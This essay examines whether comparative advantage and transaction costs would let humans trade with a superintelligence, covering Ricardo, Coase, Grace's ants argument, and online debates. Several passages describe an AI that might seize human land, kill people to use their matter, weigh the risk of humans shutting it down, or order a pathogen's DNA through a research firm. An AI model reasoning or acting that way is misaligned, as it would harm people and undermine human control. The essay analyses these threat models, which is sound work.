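# Transaction costs and communication barriers in trade between advanced AI and humans

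## The question and the economics behind it

One proposal is that people could fare well alongside far more capable machines by trading with them. It rests on an old result in the economics of international trade, that two producers can both gain from exchange even when one is better at everything. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) describes a common conversation in which someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with us instead of killing us, and someone else replies that we don't trade with ants. Grace takes the reply to mean that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. She thinks this is broadly wrong about ants, and puts more weight on our inability to talk to them.

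A narrower objection concerns transaction costs. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at practically every task, wants a job done and a human is willing to do it. The AI has to find that human, explain the job, wait, check the result and hold the human to the terms. All of this takes time or computing power that the AI could use for something else. Could those resources be worth more to the AI than the human's work? If so, the AI does better to leave the human out, however low the wage.

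### Cloth and wine

The result about weak and strong producers comes from the English economist David Ricardo, who published it in 1817. Ricardo supposed that in England a certain quantity of cloth takes 100 men a year to make, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal the same cloth takes 90 men and the same wine takes 80. Modern retellings often use hours of work instead of men, which doesn't change the arithmetic.

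| Hours of work | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | Both, without trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning that it can produce each with fewer resources than England needs. England still has something to offer because trade depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time or resources. In the 90 hours Portugal needs to make a unit of cloth, it could make 1.125 units of wine. In the 100 hours England needs, it could make only about 0.83. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it gives up less wine per unit of cloth than Portugal does. By the same reasoning, Portugal has a comparative advantage in wine.

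Now suppose England makes two units of cloth and Portugal makes two units of wine, and they swap one unit of cloth for one of wine. Each country still ends up with one unit of each good, but England has worked 200 hours instead of 220, and Portugal 160 instead of 170. The 30 hours saved are the gains from trade, which measure how much better off the two parties together are with the exchange than without it.

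Moving production of a unit of cloth from Portugal to England adds 10 hours of work, because England is the slower weaver, but moving production of a unit of wine from England to Portugal saves 40. The gain is 30 hours, even though neither country has become faster at making either good. In a sentence reprinted by the Future of Freedom Foundation, Ricardo explains that Portugal would accept the slower weaver because its capital obtains more English cloth when put into wine than it could produce by making cloth at home.

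So the two sides gain from trade only if their ratios differ. Suppose a person needs one minute to spell-check a document and two minutes to choose the colours for a chart, while an AI needs one microsecond and two microseconds. Neither has a comparative advantage in either task, so neither can gain by swapping them. But it would be a strange coincidence if the AI were faster by exactly the same factor at every task, so humans would almost certainly keep some comparative advantage, though how much it would be worth is much less certain.

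For an AI, the opportunity cost of a task is mostly the other work its computing power could have done. A 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib illustrates this with radiology. Algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but a radiologist also talks to the patient and coordinates with other doctors. The computing power needed for those conversations could be used to read thousands of other scans, so the essay argues for leaving the conversations to the radiologist. This reasoning holds as long as computing power is scarce enough that having the conversations would mean giving up valuable scans.

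### What a deal costs

The two countries in Ricardo's example save the full 30 hours only if arranging the swap takes no time. If arranging it took 30 hours, they would gain nothing. Most textbook examples don't mention this assumption, but some do. *Comparatively Speaking* compares a person who can produce ten pages of text or five pages of diagrams in a day with a slower colleague who can produce five or three. The fast worker gives up two pages of text to draw a page of diagrams, while the slow worker gives up only one and two-thirds, so the slow worker should draw, "setting aside transaction costs". The entire gain on a page of diagrams is a third of a page of text, and any time the two spend agreeing on what the diagram should look like reduces that gain.

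The British economist Ronald Coase was the first to build a theory on such costs. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), he asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production without anyone in charge. Inside a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because a price has changed. Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces this series of contracts with a single one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

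Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods. Someone buying goods can state the main points in advance, but someone buying services over a long period often does not yet know which of several things they will want done, and has to leave the details for later. An AI that hired humans would mostly be buying services, which is the harder case.

Oliver Williamson, an American economist who developed Coase's approach from the 1970s onwards, focused more on what happens after the parties sign a contract. People cannot foresee everything, so their contracts have gaps, which some people will exploit. Williamson argued that the parties pay to draft and negotiate an agreement, and then to police it, adapt it when circumstances change and settle disputes.

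Together these ideas give the usual meaning of transaction cost: the cost of finding a partner, agreeing on a deal, checking that it is carried out and enforcing it. For an AI that wants a human to do a job, the parts would look like this:

- Search: finding a person who is able to do the job and free to do it.
- Bargaining: settling the price and the content of the job, which includes explaining the job well enough for the person to do it.
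- Monitoring: checking whether the person did the work, and did it correctly. Computer scientists tend to call this verification.
- Enforcement: getting the person to keep to the terms, or getting compensation if they don't.

The overhead is the part of this that falls on the AI for one task, measured in its own time or computing power. It includes repairing work that came back wrong.

Not all economists use the term so broadly. The reference article *Transaction Costs* distinguishes a neoclassical literature, which it dates to the early 1950s, from the tradition that claims descent from Coase. Neoclassical writers define transaction costs more narrowly and often model them just like a transport charge or a tax. That model is reasonable for a single task, since explaining and checking act as a charge on each job. A fixed charge is a poor model of enforcement, because the cost of enforcing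 a deal depends on how strong the two sides are.

An office example shows how the cost of explaining a task can exceed the savings from delegating it. Econlib quotes Peter Gallagher on a lawyer who earns $200 an hour and types faster and more accurately than her $25-an-hour secretary. The standard lesson is that she should delegate the typing anyway. Gallagher mentions that under pressure she sometimes wonders whether to do the work herself, and for some jobs she would be right to. Suppose a short reply to a client takes her two minutes to type, or about $6.70 of her time. The secretary would need four minutes, which cost less than $2, so delegating seems to save $5. But if the lawyer needs five minutes to explain what to include and what to leave out, she spends almost $17 of her own time to save $5, so she is better off typing the reply herself. The secretary still has the comparative advantage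 in typing, and for a forty-page contract the same five minutes of explanation would be worthwhile.

When transaction costs outweigh the gains from delegating a letter, a lawyer who types it herself is making the best of the costs she faces and has not lost an opportunity. The same would be true of an AI that did without humans for that reason. A Cato Institute article on market failure makes the general point that gains from trade go unrealised whenever a trade would be worthwhile only at zero transaction cost.

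### The objection in 2010

People were arguing about whether comparative advantage would ensure that people could find jobs despite automation before they applied the idea to superintelligence. *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009) is a reply to *The Economist*'s Free Exchange blog, which had held that it would.

The version with slow-thinking humans comes from a discussion at the end of October 2010 on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. On 29 October, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) published *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, which argued against the view that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably not keep humans around. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, held that view, and many LessWrong readers shared it. They had started a thread on Goertzel's essay by the next day.

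One participant there argued that a highly intelligent system would cooperate with humans because it would otherwise miss potentially endless exchanges that benefit both sides. Others asked why it should cooperate with humans if it could do everything they could, and brought up E. coli, which people can grow on demand. The defender of cooperation then asked whether the AI shouldn't cooperate if that took fewer resources than doing the job itself, counting time and the effort of acquiring knowledge. Someone added that a sufficiently clever AI should understand comparative advantage.

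A commenter objected to that remark, writing that the law of comparative advantage relies on assumptions that are unlikely to hold between a superintelligence and humans. One is that transaction costs are small enough not to cancel the gains from trade. A superintelligence might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking humans and waiting for the result, perhaps with some of its processes idle, than doing the job itself. Citing another participant, Nesov, the commenter also listed the assumption that the AI cannot build a more desirable trading partner out of the human's component parts.

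The comment does not estimate any of these costs. It says that a superintelligence "may" need more resources, and the whole argument depends on whether one would. The point about idle processes seems weaker, since a system with other work can switch to it while a human is thinking. Waiting causes a significant loss only when the next step depends on the human's answer or when a late answer has lost its value.

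The part about requests is harder to dismiss, because the AI's gain from a trade can be tiny when measured in its own resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with invented numbers. A human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human trades a video for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10, which is what a ten-watt lamp uses in one second. Even if the human accepted one hamburger per video, and so gained nothing, the AI would save only 15 joules. The trade is worthwhile for the AI only if ordering, receiving and checking the video takes less energy than it saves.

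### Whether trade happens, what it pays, and whether the AI would rather take

The 2010 discussion, like many later ones, mixed together three questions: whether trade would take place at all, whether it would pay humans enough to live on, and whether the AI would rather take what humans have than trade for it. The transaction-cost objection addresses only the first, so refuting it would leave the other two open.

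The defenders of trade have a weaker case on pay. Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, no law of economics ensures that there are as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs pay above some threshold. In the comments on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, readers discuss the worry that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough to eat. One reports that Maxwell Tabarrok, who defends the optimistic view, conceded the point. The Econlib essay cites a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the worker's skills. Transaction costs make this worse for the worker, because an AI would pay at most what it would spend doing the job itself, minus the overhead of dealing with the human.

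The same essay cites the physical limits of chips as reassurance, but a ceiling on transistor density does not tell us where the price of running AI will stop falling. The essay reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It calculates that shrinking transistors to the width of a carbon atom would improve density only about another 140-fold. However, density changed little in those two years, so most of the fall in cost must have had other causes.

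Ricardo's result does not address taking, because it compares trade only with being left alone. Each country's outside option, meaning what it gets if no deal is made, is to go on making its own cloth and wine. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never had such an option, since they did not choose to trade with their owners and could not leave. *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that even when two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, one of them may do better by killing the other. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, uses the example of horses to show that work may not pay for the worker's upkeep. He uses the land of the Native Americans to show that a stronger party may gain more from expropriation, taking another party's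 resources without paying for them, than from trade.

Transaction costs only partly affect whether an AI would take what it wants from humans by force. Forced workers need instructions and checking just as hired ones do, so a high overhead would make human labour unattractive to an AI whether or not it paid the workers. This overhead doesn't apply to seizing land and sunlight, which need no instructions.

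## The argument from ants

Grace rejects both parts of the usual explanation for why we don't trade with ants, namely that they have nothing we want and that we could take it if they did. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Ants could do work that is worth more to us than it would cost to pay them.
2. We could not get most of that work by force.
3. We still don't trade with them, because we cannot communicate with them.
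4. An advanced AI could communicate with us.
5. So our failure to trade with ants gives us little reason to think that an AI would not trade with us.

To show that ants could be useful, she lists 19 things they can do. Some are cleaning jobs in places that people have trouble reaching, such as crevices, the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings. Ants could also dig a tunnel for a garden pipe, carry glue to a crack or check the inside of a wall for smoke. Farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. The last and least demanding item is leaving our houses before we go to the trouble of killing them.

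Grace points out that attacking an ant colony would get us only its dirt and the tiny mouthfuls of our food that the ants were eating. She thinks people mistakenly imagine trade as a swap of objects with fixed values, where a strong enough party can always steal the objects instead. Labour is different because it doesn't exist until someone does it.

This part of the argument carries over to humans and AI less well than the rest, because a common language makes both trade and forced labour easier. We can't force ants to clean a pipe largely because we can't tell them to clean it. Anyone who could make ants an offer could also threaten them, and one reader on LessWrong guessed that the "trade" would in practice be "do this stuff or we kill you".

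Grace does not conclude that an AI will trade with us. She grants that AI systems will probably do everything humans do eventually, which would make us less useful to them than talking ants could be to us. But she sees no reason for that to happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, so humans might keep a number of niche uses for a while.

### What a colony could earn

An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs about $3. Ants that forage for themselves usually gather more than they eat, so a colony might demand more than subsistence, and Grace raises the pay to $5 a day.

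To estimate what the ants would do in return, Grace considers meat ants, which need weeks to strip an animal carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs, the weight of one bread roll, fall on the floor of a small cafeteria in a day. A colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

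The ants' price is per day and the person's is per hour, so which is cheaper depends on how long a person takes to clean the floor. Five dollars buys about eight and a half minutes of human cleaning, so a fast sweeper who finished in five minutes, for less than $3, would be a better choice than the ants. If the floor takes half an hour, the person costs $17.50 and the ants save $12.50. The cafeteria would have to use that saving to cover the rest of the deal, such as telling the ants which floor to clean, checking it afterwards and keeping them out of the kitchen. At $35 an hour, the saving would pay for about 21 minutes of somebody's time each day.

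The estimate is also uncertain because Grace pays a million ants but takes their speed from a colony whose size she doesn't give. If 100,000 ants can strip the bandicoot in three weeks, the same work costs 50 cents a day. If it takes ten million, it costs $50 a day, and hiring a person would be cheaper for the cafeteria. Still, she deliberately chose a task at which ants have little advantage over people. Cleaning the inside of a pipe is far harder for a person than sweeping a floor, and probably not much harder for an ant, so it seems safe to accept that some ant labour would be worth buying.

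### Four conditions for a deal

A reply on LessWrong, apparently by Yudkowsky, makes communication only one of four conditions. Trade with ant colonies would work if and only if:

- we could communicate with them cheaply;
- they kept their bargains;
- we could find some useful class of tasks that they would do reliably;
- we could not make a technology that did the same work with fewer resources.

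Breeding or engineering ants that ate less and took a smaller share of the gains would count as such a technology. According to the reply, this condition is the most important and is the one that fails between humans and a superintelligence, because some technology can do anything a human does with fewer resources than the human needs.

The illustration comes from *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep captive humans as a source of electricity. The machines could have talked to people and offered to pay them to pedal generator bikes instead. Some people would have taken the job and kept at it, but the scheme would still fail because pedalling is an inefficient way to generate electricity. Yudkowsky (2000) had complained about the film long before, in an email headed *Re: Matrix*. A correspondent had asked whether the AI couldn't have found a better source of energy than humans,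 and Yudkowsky agreed that "all human body heat is recycled solar energy to begin with".

The commenter who replied expects no trade at all between humans and a superintelligence, but for reasons other than the transaction costs of explaining a job, enforcing bargains and checking the work. Another commenter agreed that communication with humans would probably be easy and that they would probably do tasks reliably, but doubted that they would keep their bargains, since some people would sabotage a deal they found insulting.

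### Whether a cheaper technology rules out trade

If the reply were only that an AI could do every human job with fewer resources, it would describe an absolute advantage like Portugal's, which does not by itself rule out trade.

The argument becomes stronger once we count what humans consume. In Ricardo's example, Portugal cannot turn the food that English weavers eat into more Portuguese weavers. An AI might be able to turn the resources that support human workers into more machine labor. Suppose a field grows enough food for one person, who does one job a day. If the AI covered that field with solar panels, it could power machines that do ten such jobs a day.

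If the person owns the field and will live there in any case, the AI can pay for the job with anything it can provide using less than a tenth of a field's daily output. Both sides gain if the person finds the payment worth a day's work. But if the AI controls the field and uses it to feed the person, it gives up ten jobs to get one. The AI has the same machines in both cases, so the outcome depends on who controls the field.

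The AI could get the field without seizing it, by offering the landlord more rent. A person who rents the field earns at most the value of one job a day, while the field is worth ten jobs a day to anyone with the machines. This is the same ceiling on wages that Econlib describes, viewed in terms of the worker's living costs.

One reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes nearly this argument. If AIs can replace humans perfectly and need fewer physical resources, humans have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because the resources that sustain them would yield more labour if used for AIs. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* shows how small those resources might look to an AI that collected all the Sun's light. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of that light, the same proportion as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. A commenter on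 *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* thinks that even if people could produce more with $77 of sunlight than a superintelligence could, the superintelligence could probably force them to produce it.

So the reply has to assume both that machines can do anything humans do with fewer resources and that the AI can get hold of the resources humans live on. Another LessWrong commenter combined the two assumptions, writing that what matters is whether an AI can kill humans and use their matter and energy to build something more useful than humanity. The same commenter suggested weighing the expected gain from trading with humans against the expected loss if humans shut the AI down or built a rival.

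It is hard to dispute that machines could eventually do most work with fewer resources than humans. A human body uses much of its energy just to stay alive, and evolution did not shape it for welding or bookkeeping. But the generator bike is an unusually easy case, since electricity is the same whoever makes it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sports and companionship as work where some customers may insist on a human. Those customers are themselves human, so an AI would pay for such work only if it shared their preference. One commenter thought that an AI trained on human material might come to want "authentic" human goods, but that it might satisfy this taste by keeping people in a kind of zoo.

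People keep cows because they cannot yet build a machine that turns grass and water into milk and more copies of itself. Evolved organisms still outperform machines in many such niches, including the ant's. Similarly, a machine that would be better than a human worker has to be designed and built before it can replace anyone, and until then the human may be cheaper.

On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, readers of Grace's essay disagreed about whether this would matter. Rob Bensinger argued that flesh-and-blood humans are the best physical infrastructure for only an extremely narrow range of goals, so an AI that kept humans only for their usefulness would inevitably phase them out. He also doubted that an AI would ever be strong enough to take control but too weak to expect a benefit from phasing humans out. Another reader, Teddy_, objected that AI at the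 time could do nothing without humans, and that nobody had explained to him how it would end this dependence.

In Bensinger's argument, an AI never has power over humans while still needing their work. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that this could happen if an AI defeated humanity through some specialised skill before it could cheaply reproduce most human labour. That is possible, but humans would then be useful only for a time, and a short time if the AI could use its new power to build replacements.

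### Lacking the words and lacking the concepts

Several LessWrong readers thought that Grace overstated the importance of communication. One wrote that ants are physically capable of the jobs on her list but lack the minds for them, and can help people only with jobs close to something they evolved to do. Another returned to the cafeteria example and asked whether ants that had accepted five kilograms of sugar for cleaning the floor could make a plan, tell when the floor was clean enough, or work out where to put the crumbs if a janitor had moved the bin since the day before.

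People can send ants some messages. Poisoned bait amounts to a false message that something is good to eat, and a chemist could reproduce pheromones, the chemicals that ants use as signals. But an ant lacks the concepts to understand an offer like "clean this floor every day and we will pay you on Friday." A translator can help two parties who lack a common language, but if one party lacks the necessary concepts, the other has to simplify the job until it needs only concepts they share, or give up.

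Grace partly anticipated this. She wrote that the obstacle might be "more than the language barrier", and mentioned that ants may have too few concepts and lack the memory and consistent identity needed to keep a promise made five minutes ago. This weakens her contrast with AI. If ants fail as trading partners because they lack concepts, an AI's ability to speak English doesn't settle whether humans could trade with it, since its deals might depend on ideas that we cannot form.

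She answers that productive trade requires far less than the full range of the cleverer party's concepts. A comparison from the LessWrong discussion supports her. Drug companies pay contract research organisations to carry out specified experiments. A drug company can order a set of compounds without revealing which disease it hopes to treat, and the chemists need to understand only the compounds.

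Such firms do well when the customer can specify the job completely, but less well when they need to know the customer's strategy. Another reader imagined an AI that wants humans to build an advanced gadget. The instructions might be so long that people make mistakes following them. The AI could write simpler instructions and design a gadget that even careless builders would get right, but that might take more work than building the gadget without human help.

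Missing concepts, then, seem to raise the cost of trade with humans rather than prevent it. A person who finds that the bin has moved can look for it or ask where it is. People, unlike ants, can also learn a new concept if someone takes the time to teach it. Missing concepts would still reduce the range of jobs worth giving to humans, especially where the AI could not describe in advance what it wanted.

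A further problem is that human workers who carry out instructions without understanding their purpose may be unable to judge whether the deal is a good one. The commenter who brought up contract research gave the example of a rogue AI that orders a DNA sequence from a research firm. The firm could fill the order without knowing that the sequence encoded a pathogen that would kill everyone.

### Deals to get out of the way

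Grace's best example of a deal that requires few concepts is one in which ants agree to leave a house. If we could offer to spare them, or to put a plate of honey in the garden, in return for all of them leaving at once, both sides would gain. She uses the example to answer people who think that being unable to communicate is just one more way of being useless. She replies that even a creature with no skills can add value by moving out of the way, if someone can ask it to.

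One reader thought the ants would accept this deal and leave, but come back within a week, since they can't reason about the future. Another pointed out that ants are small and hard to find, so they could take the payment and go on eating for a long time before anyone noticed. The householder would then have to buy the poison anyway. An agreement to stay away, unlike one simply to leave now, requires the idea of a lasting promise and some way to check that the ants keep it. Humans understand lasting promises, so between humans and an AI the difficulty would be trust and enforcement.

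The price is a bigger problem. Suppose that poisoning the ants would cost $20, and they offer to leave for $1. A householder who thinks only about money should accept, unless, as one commenter observed, the ants would leave for nothing if they believed a threat to poison them. Another commenter doubted that people would pay even if it saved them money. If citizens of one country settled in another without permission, and offered to go home for $1,000 because killing them would cost $20,000, the government would regard this as extortion. The same commenter thought that people might well pay ants to leave an empty lot where they had lived for years, though the nest might be worth more to the ants than a builder would offer.

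Humans would be to an AI what the ants on the empty lot are to us. Such a deal would save the AI the cost of removing us by force, so it would pay us no more than that cost, and this limit falls as force gets cheaper. The ants in the house gain from the deal only compared with being poisoned, and may be worse off than if they were left alone. Grace's example does show the value of being able to receive a warning, which ants cannot do, but it gives much less support to the hope that people would live well by trading.

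### Animals that understand us

A different objection concerns animals that people can communicate with. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, replied to Grace on LessWrong that humans make productive use of many animals, some of which even understand payment and exchange, but don't trade with them. The film dog Lassie may earn millions for her trainer, but she gets a biscuit and a scratch behind the ears, and if she behaves badly, people can breed a dog that behaves better. Gwern's example of an animal that would not cooperate is the Syrian wild ass, which is now extinct. People found that horses were better mounts.

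One dog owner answered that they would gladly give their dog many treats in exchange for not eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but could not explain the offer to the dog. This is a fair point, since better communication would probably produce more trades between dogs and their owners. However, the owner would still decide where the dog lives and whether it has puppies.

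On the EA Forum, a reader called Robin defended a broad definition of trade that would include beekeepers taking honey from bees in return for syrup. In Robin's view, an exploitative exchange is still a trade. Lorenzo Buonanno objected, quoting a LessWrong comment that slave owners did not trade with slaves. The disagreement is partly about what "trade" means. For how people would fare, it matters more whether the exchange gives the weaker party a better life than it would otherwise have had.

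Slavery is also a cleaner test than dogs. Dogs understand only a little of what we say, so perhaps they would earn more if they understood everything. Many enslaved people shared a language with their owners, understood bargains and promises, and could do almost any job the owners wanted. The owners had to instruct and supervise them, and found this worthwhile. The owners paid no wages because they could use force, backed by law, to stop the workers from leaving, not because of a language barrier or high transaction costs.

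Slave owners needed the labour, unlike the AI Yudkowsky has in mind, which would have cheaper machines. Gwern's objection therefore applies mainly to a period in which an AI has power over people and still has a use for them. In that period, good communication would help make humans useful, but it would not ensure that anyone paid them.

### The dispute of November 2025

The argument came up again in November 2025, when Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published a small web tool that illustrates comparative advantage. The tool divides work between humans and AIs, and gives humans tasks even when the AIs are better at everything. Simon Lermen criticised it in *Comparative advantage and AI*, the LessWrong post that points out that killing a trading partner may be more advantageous than trading.

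Lermen's main objection was that the argument proves too much. If comparative advantage kept weaker parties safe, it should have protected ants and Native Americans, with whom he said settlers "didn't trade much". A commenter called this wildly mistaken and listed the fur trade, the deerskin trade, large land purchases, and the use of wampum (Native American shell beads) as legal currency in Massachusetts. Lermen replied that trade was still minor compared with theft. Whatever the proportions, colonists both traded with Native Americans and took their land, so the existence of trade does not show that the weaker party is safe.

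He also objected to the fixed numbers in the tool, which divides work among ten humans and ten AIs. Companies can keep adding AIs, and each addition makes it less likely that an AI has to give up something valuable to do a job itself. In the tool's best allocation, the humans make craft goods and give therapy to other humans. An AI that wants neither has no reason to trade with humans, even if they have a comparative advantage in craft goods. People could still trade with one another if they kept the land and energy they need.

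A reader directed Lermen to Grace's list of 19 services. Lermen found her essay unusually weak. He objected, for example, that no ant could spy for us on whether China is building new submarines, because no ant could understand the question. This objection works for spying but is weak against services such as leaving the house. Lermen added that people can't build reliable robots as small as ants, whereas a superintelligence could build something better than a human for any job it wanted done. Grace had already conceded most of this in 2023, when she wrote that ants can do many things we can't and that the same might not be true of us and AI.

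Another commenter replaced the ants with mosquitoes. If mosquitoes could make agreements, people could give them stored blood from cattle or pigs in exchange for not being bitten. The commenter thought this would be cheaper than eradicating them, and that progress which made eradication cheaper should make stored blood cheaper too. Trade fails in this example because the two sides can't coordinate, however unequal their power. Someone replied that an AI would incur the cost of killing us only once and could use our resources from then on. Ignoring interest, a single cost of 100 is lower than a yearly cost of 5 over any period longer than 20 years.

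One participant in that exchange did raise the transaction-cost objection, writing that it would probably take a superintelligence less time and effort to kill us, or deprive us of resources, than to get useful thinking out of us. The participant gave no estimate, and the remark combines two comparisons that need separate answers, since an AI that finds human labour too troublesome to use could leave people alone.

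*On comparative advantage and AGI* took a position between the two sides. It argued that Lermen's post attacked a view nobody held, since Krier had acknowledged that comparative advantage is not enough for humans to flourish. Lermen, posting as SLermen, replied that the conditions for comparative advantage are not meaningfully met, because an AI can get more for its money by doing the work itself. He was told that the principle nearly always applies in theory but hardly matters, since wages can fall to zero while it applies.

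The two sides also had different kinds of AI in mind. One reader protested that Krier was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system roughly as capable as a person across most tasks. Lermen pointed out that the tool also had a section on superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On comparative advantage and AGI* concluded that the disagreement is almost always about what AI will be able to do rather than economics. This fits most of the exchange. If AI becomes cheap enough and capable enough at every task, it follows almost directly that the price of labour falls towards zero, and people who expect jobs to survive usually doubt that AI will become either that cheap or that capable.

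### How much an analogy can settle

Grace's ants are a good counterexample to the claim that a far more powerful party never gains from dealing with a weaker one, because we could gain from dealing with ants if they understood us. The example is less useful as evidence of what prevents trade. Ants are weak, cannot talk to us, understand very little and do not keep promises, and any of these could explain why we don't trade with them.

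Comparing several weaker parties separates the causes a little:

| Weaker party | Common language | Able to do wanted work | Free to refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | No | Yes, but rarely on request | Yes | People ignore or poison them |
| Dogs | In part | Yes | No | People own, feed and breed them |
| Horses | In part | Yes, until engines did it more cheaply | No | People owned them, then kept far fewer |
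| Enslaved people | Often | Yes | No | Owners made them work without wages |
| Native American fur traders | Often, or through interpreters | Yes | Often | Colonists bought their furs and also took land |

In these cases, whether the stronger party can use the weaker one's labour seems to depend on understanding, and whether it pays for that labour seems to depend on the weaker one's freedom to refuse. The horses show what can happen when a substitute arrives. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that their number has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe, even though people could still instruct them as well as before.

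Five cases are few, and someone who wanted a different answer could choose different ones. In the EA Forum discussion of Grace's essay, Teddy_ proposed gut bacteria, which we feed and which help us digest, though we exchange only chemical signals with them. The next reader asked whether analogies were just adding confusion.

Humans are also the stronger party in all of these cases. They cannot quickly copy themselves or rebuild an ant into a better worker, and they sometimes feel sorry for animals. An AI might differ in all of these respects. None of the comparisons provides an estimate of how much time an AI would spend explaining a job to a person and checking the result, or of what else it could have done with that time.

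## How much overhead a trade can carry

Nobody can yet measure how long a superintelligence would need to brief a human, but we can work out how long the briefing could take before the trade stopped being worthwhile. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), gives a suitable example with invented numbers. With a certain amount of computing power, an AI doctor can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. But the AI could use the same computing power to produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment loses $1,000. The human should therefore see the patient, although the AI is five times better at it.

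The essay drew a lot of criticism, some of which is answered in a new preface to the 2026 repost. Smith measures computing power in gigaflops, but calling the amount in his example one AI hour is simpler.

### Six minutes

Suppose the AI itself hires the doctor. Let p be the chance that the work succeeds, v the value of successful work and w the doctor's pay. Let c be the value of an AI hour in its best other use, and s the overhead in AI hours. On average the AI gets p × v from the doctor's work. It pays w, and it gives up c × s of engineering while it explains the job and checks the result. Hiring the doctor is worthwhile if

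p × v − w − c × s > 0

or, solving for the overhead,

s < (p × v − w) / c

The right-hand side is the break-even overhead, the most overhead a task can carry before the AI does better without the human. If the doctor always succeeds and works for free, this is 200/2,000 of an hour, or 6 minutes. If she succeeds four times out of five, it falls to 4.8 minutes.

If the doctor could earn $80 elsewhere in that hour, she will want at least that much. Paying her $80 leaves 3.6 minutes for overhead if she always succeeds and 2.4 minutes if she succeeds four times out of five. Any pay above $80 only moves some of the gain from the AI to her.

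The AI can spread some overhead across many jobs. An hour of the AI's time spent training the doctor costs $2,000, which would be far too much for a single appointment. That hour comes to 6 minutes per appointment over ten appointments and 36 seconds over a hundred. Checking is harder to spread, although an AI that trusts a worker could check one job in ten.

The formula also counts a failed job as worth zero, when its value may be negative. One LessWrong commenter imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients, and asks at what price you should accept. Suppose the finished dinner would be worth $150 and the toddler has a one in ten chance of making it. On average you would get $15 of dinner and use up $77 of food, so the toddler would have to pay you $62, plus something for your supervision. Another commenter replied that negative values fall outside the theory of comparative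 advantage. Textbook examples leave them out, but anyone who hires an unreliable worker has to include the cost of spoiled materials.

In Smith's example, the AI might have no overhead, because the patient and the doctor are both people and can arrange an appointment themselves while the AI does engineering. The objection about transaction costs applies only when an AI is the customer or the manager. Smith assumes that people own the AIs and receive the profits, though he separately worries that this might change.

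### What happens when the AI gets faster

Some people think an AI's absolute advantage could be so large that transaction costs would exceed any gains from trade. The formula seems to support this view. If an AI hour becomes worth $200,000 instead of $2,000, and the appointment is still worth $200, the break-even overhead shrinks from 6 minutes to 3.6 seconds, which is enough time to say about ten words.

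The simplest reason an AI hour would become worth 100 times more is that the AI works 100 times faster. It then also writes instructions and reads results 100 times faster, so what used to take 6 minutes takes 3.6 seconds. The overhead still costs the same, and the deal is no better or worse than before.

The human's position gets worse if the AI's other work improves more than its explanations do. An AI might learn to produce designs worth 100 times as much without becoming any quicker at telling a person what to do. The length of an explanation depends partly on what the listener already knows, so a cleverer speaker can shorten it only so far.

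Waiting is different because a faster AI doesn't make the human any faster. Suppose that explaining and checking take t AI hours at the original speed, the human takes h hours to do the job, and a share i of the AI's capacity stands idle in the meantime. If the AI becomes k times faster at everything, the overhead costs

c × t + k × c × i × h

where c is still the original value of an AI hour. The thinking part doesn't change with k, but the waiting part grows in proportion to it.

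Suppose the AI thinks for 3 minutes and leaves 1% of its capacity idle during the one-hour appointment. At its original speed, thinking costs $100 and waiting costs $20, which leaves $80, just enough to pay the doctor. When the AI is 100 times faster, thinking still costs $100 but waiting costs $2,000, so the AI loses $1,900 even if the doctor works for free. To break even with an unpaid doctor, it would have to cut the idle share to 0.05%.

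Waiting may be easy for an AI that has other work to switch to. In the meantime, it mostly just has to store what it needs to remember about the job, which takes up very little of its computing power.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about bargaining in *The Coasean Singularity?*. Economists usually assume that people want to finish a negotiation quickly because their time is valuable. A software agent is limited instead by the cost of computing power and access to online services, which is falling. It can start earlier and persist longer, for example by beginning to negotiate a summer 2027 rental in January 2026, though the person it works for may still be impatient. The essay's forecast covers software that acts for people and explicitly leaves out superintelligence.

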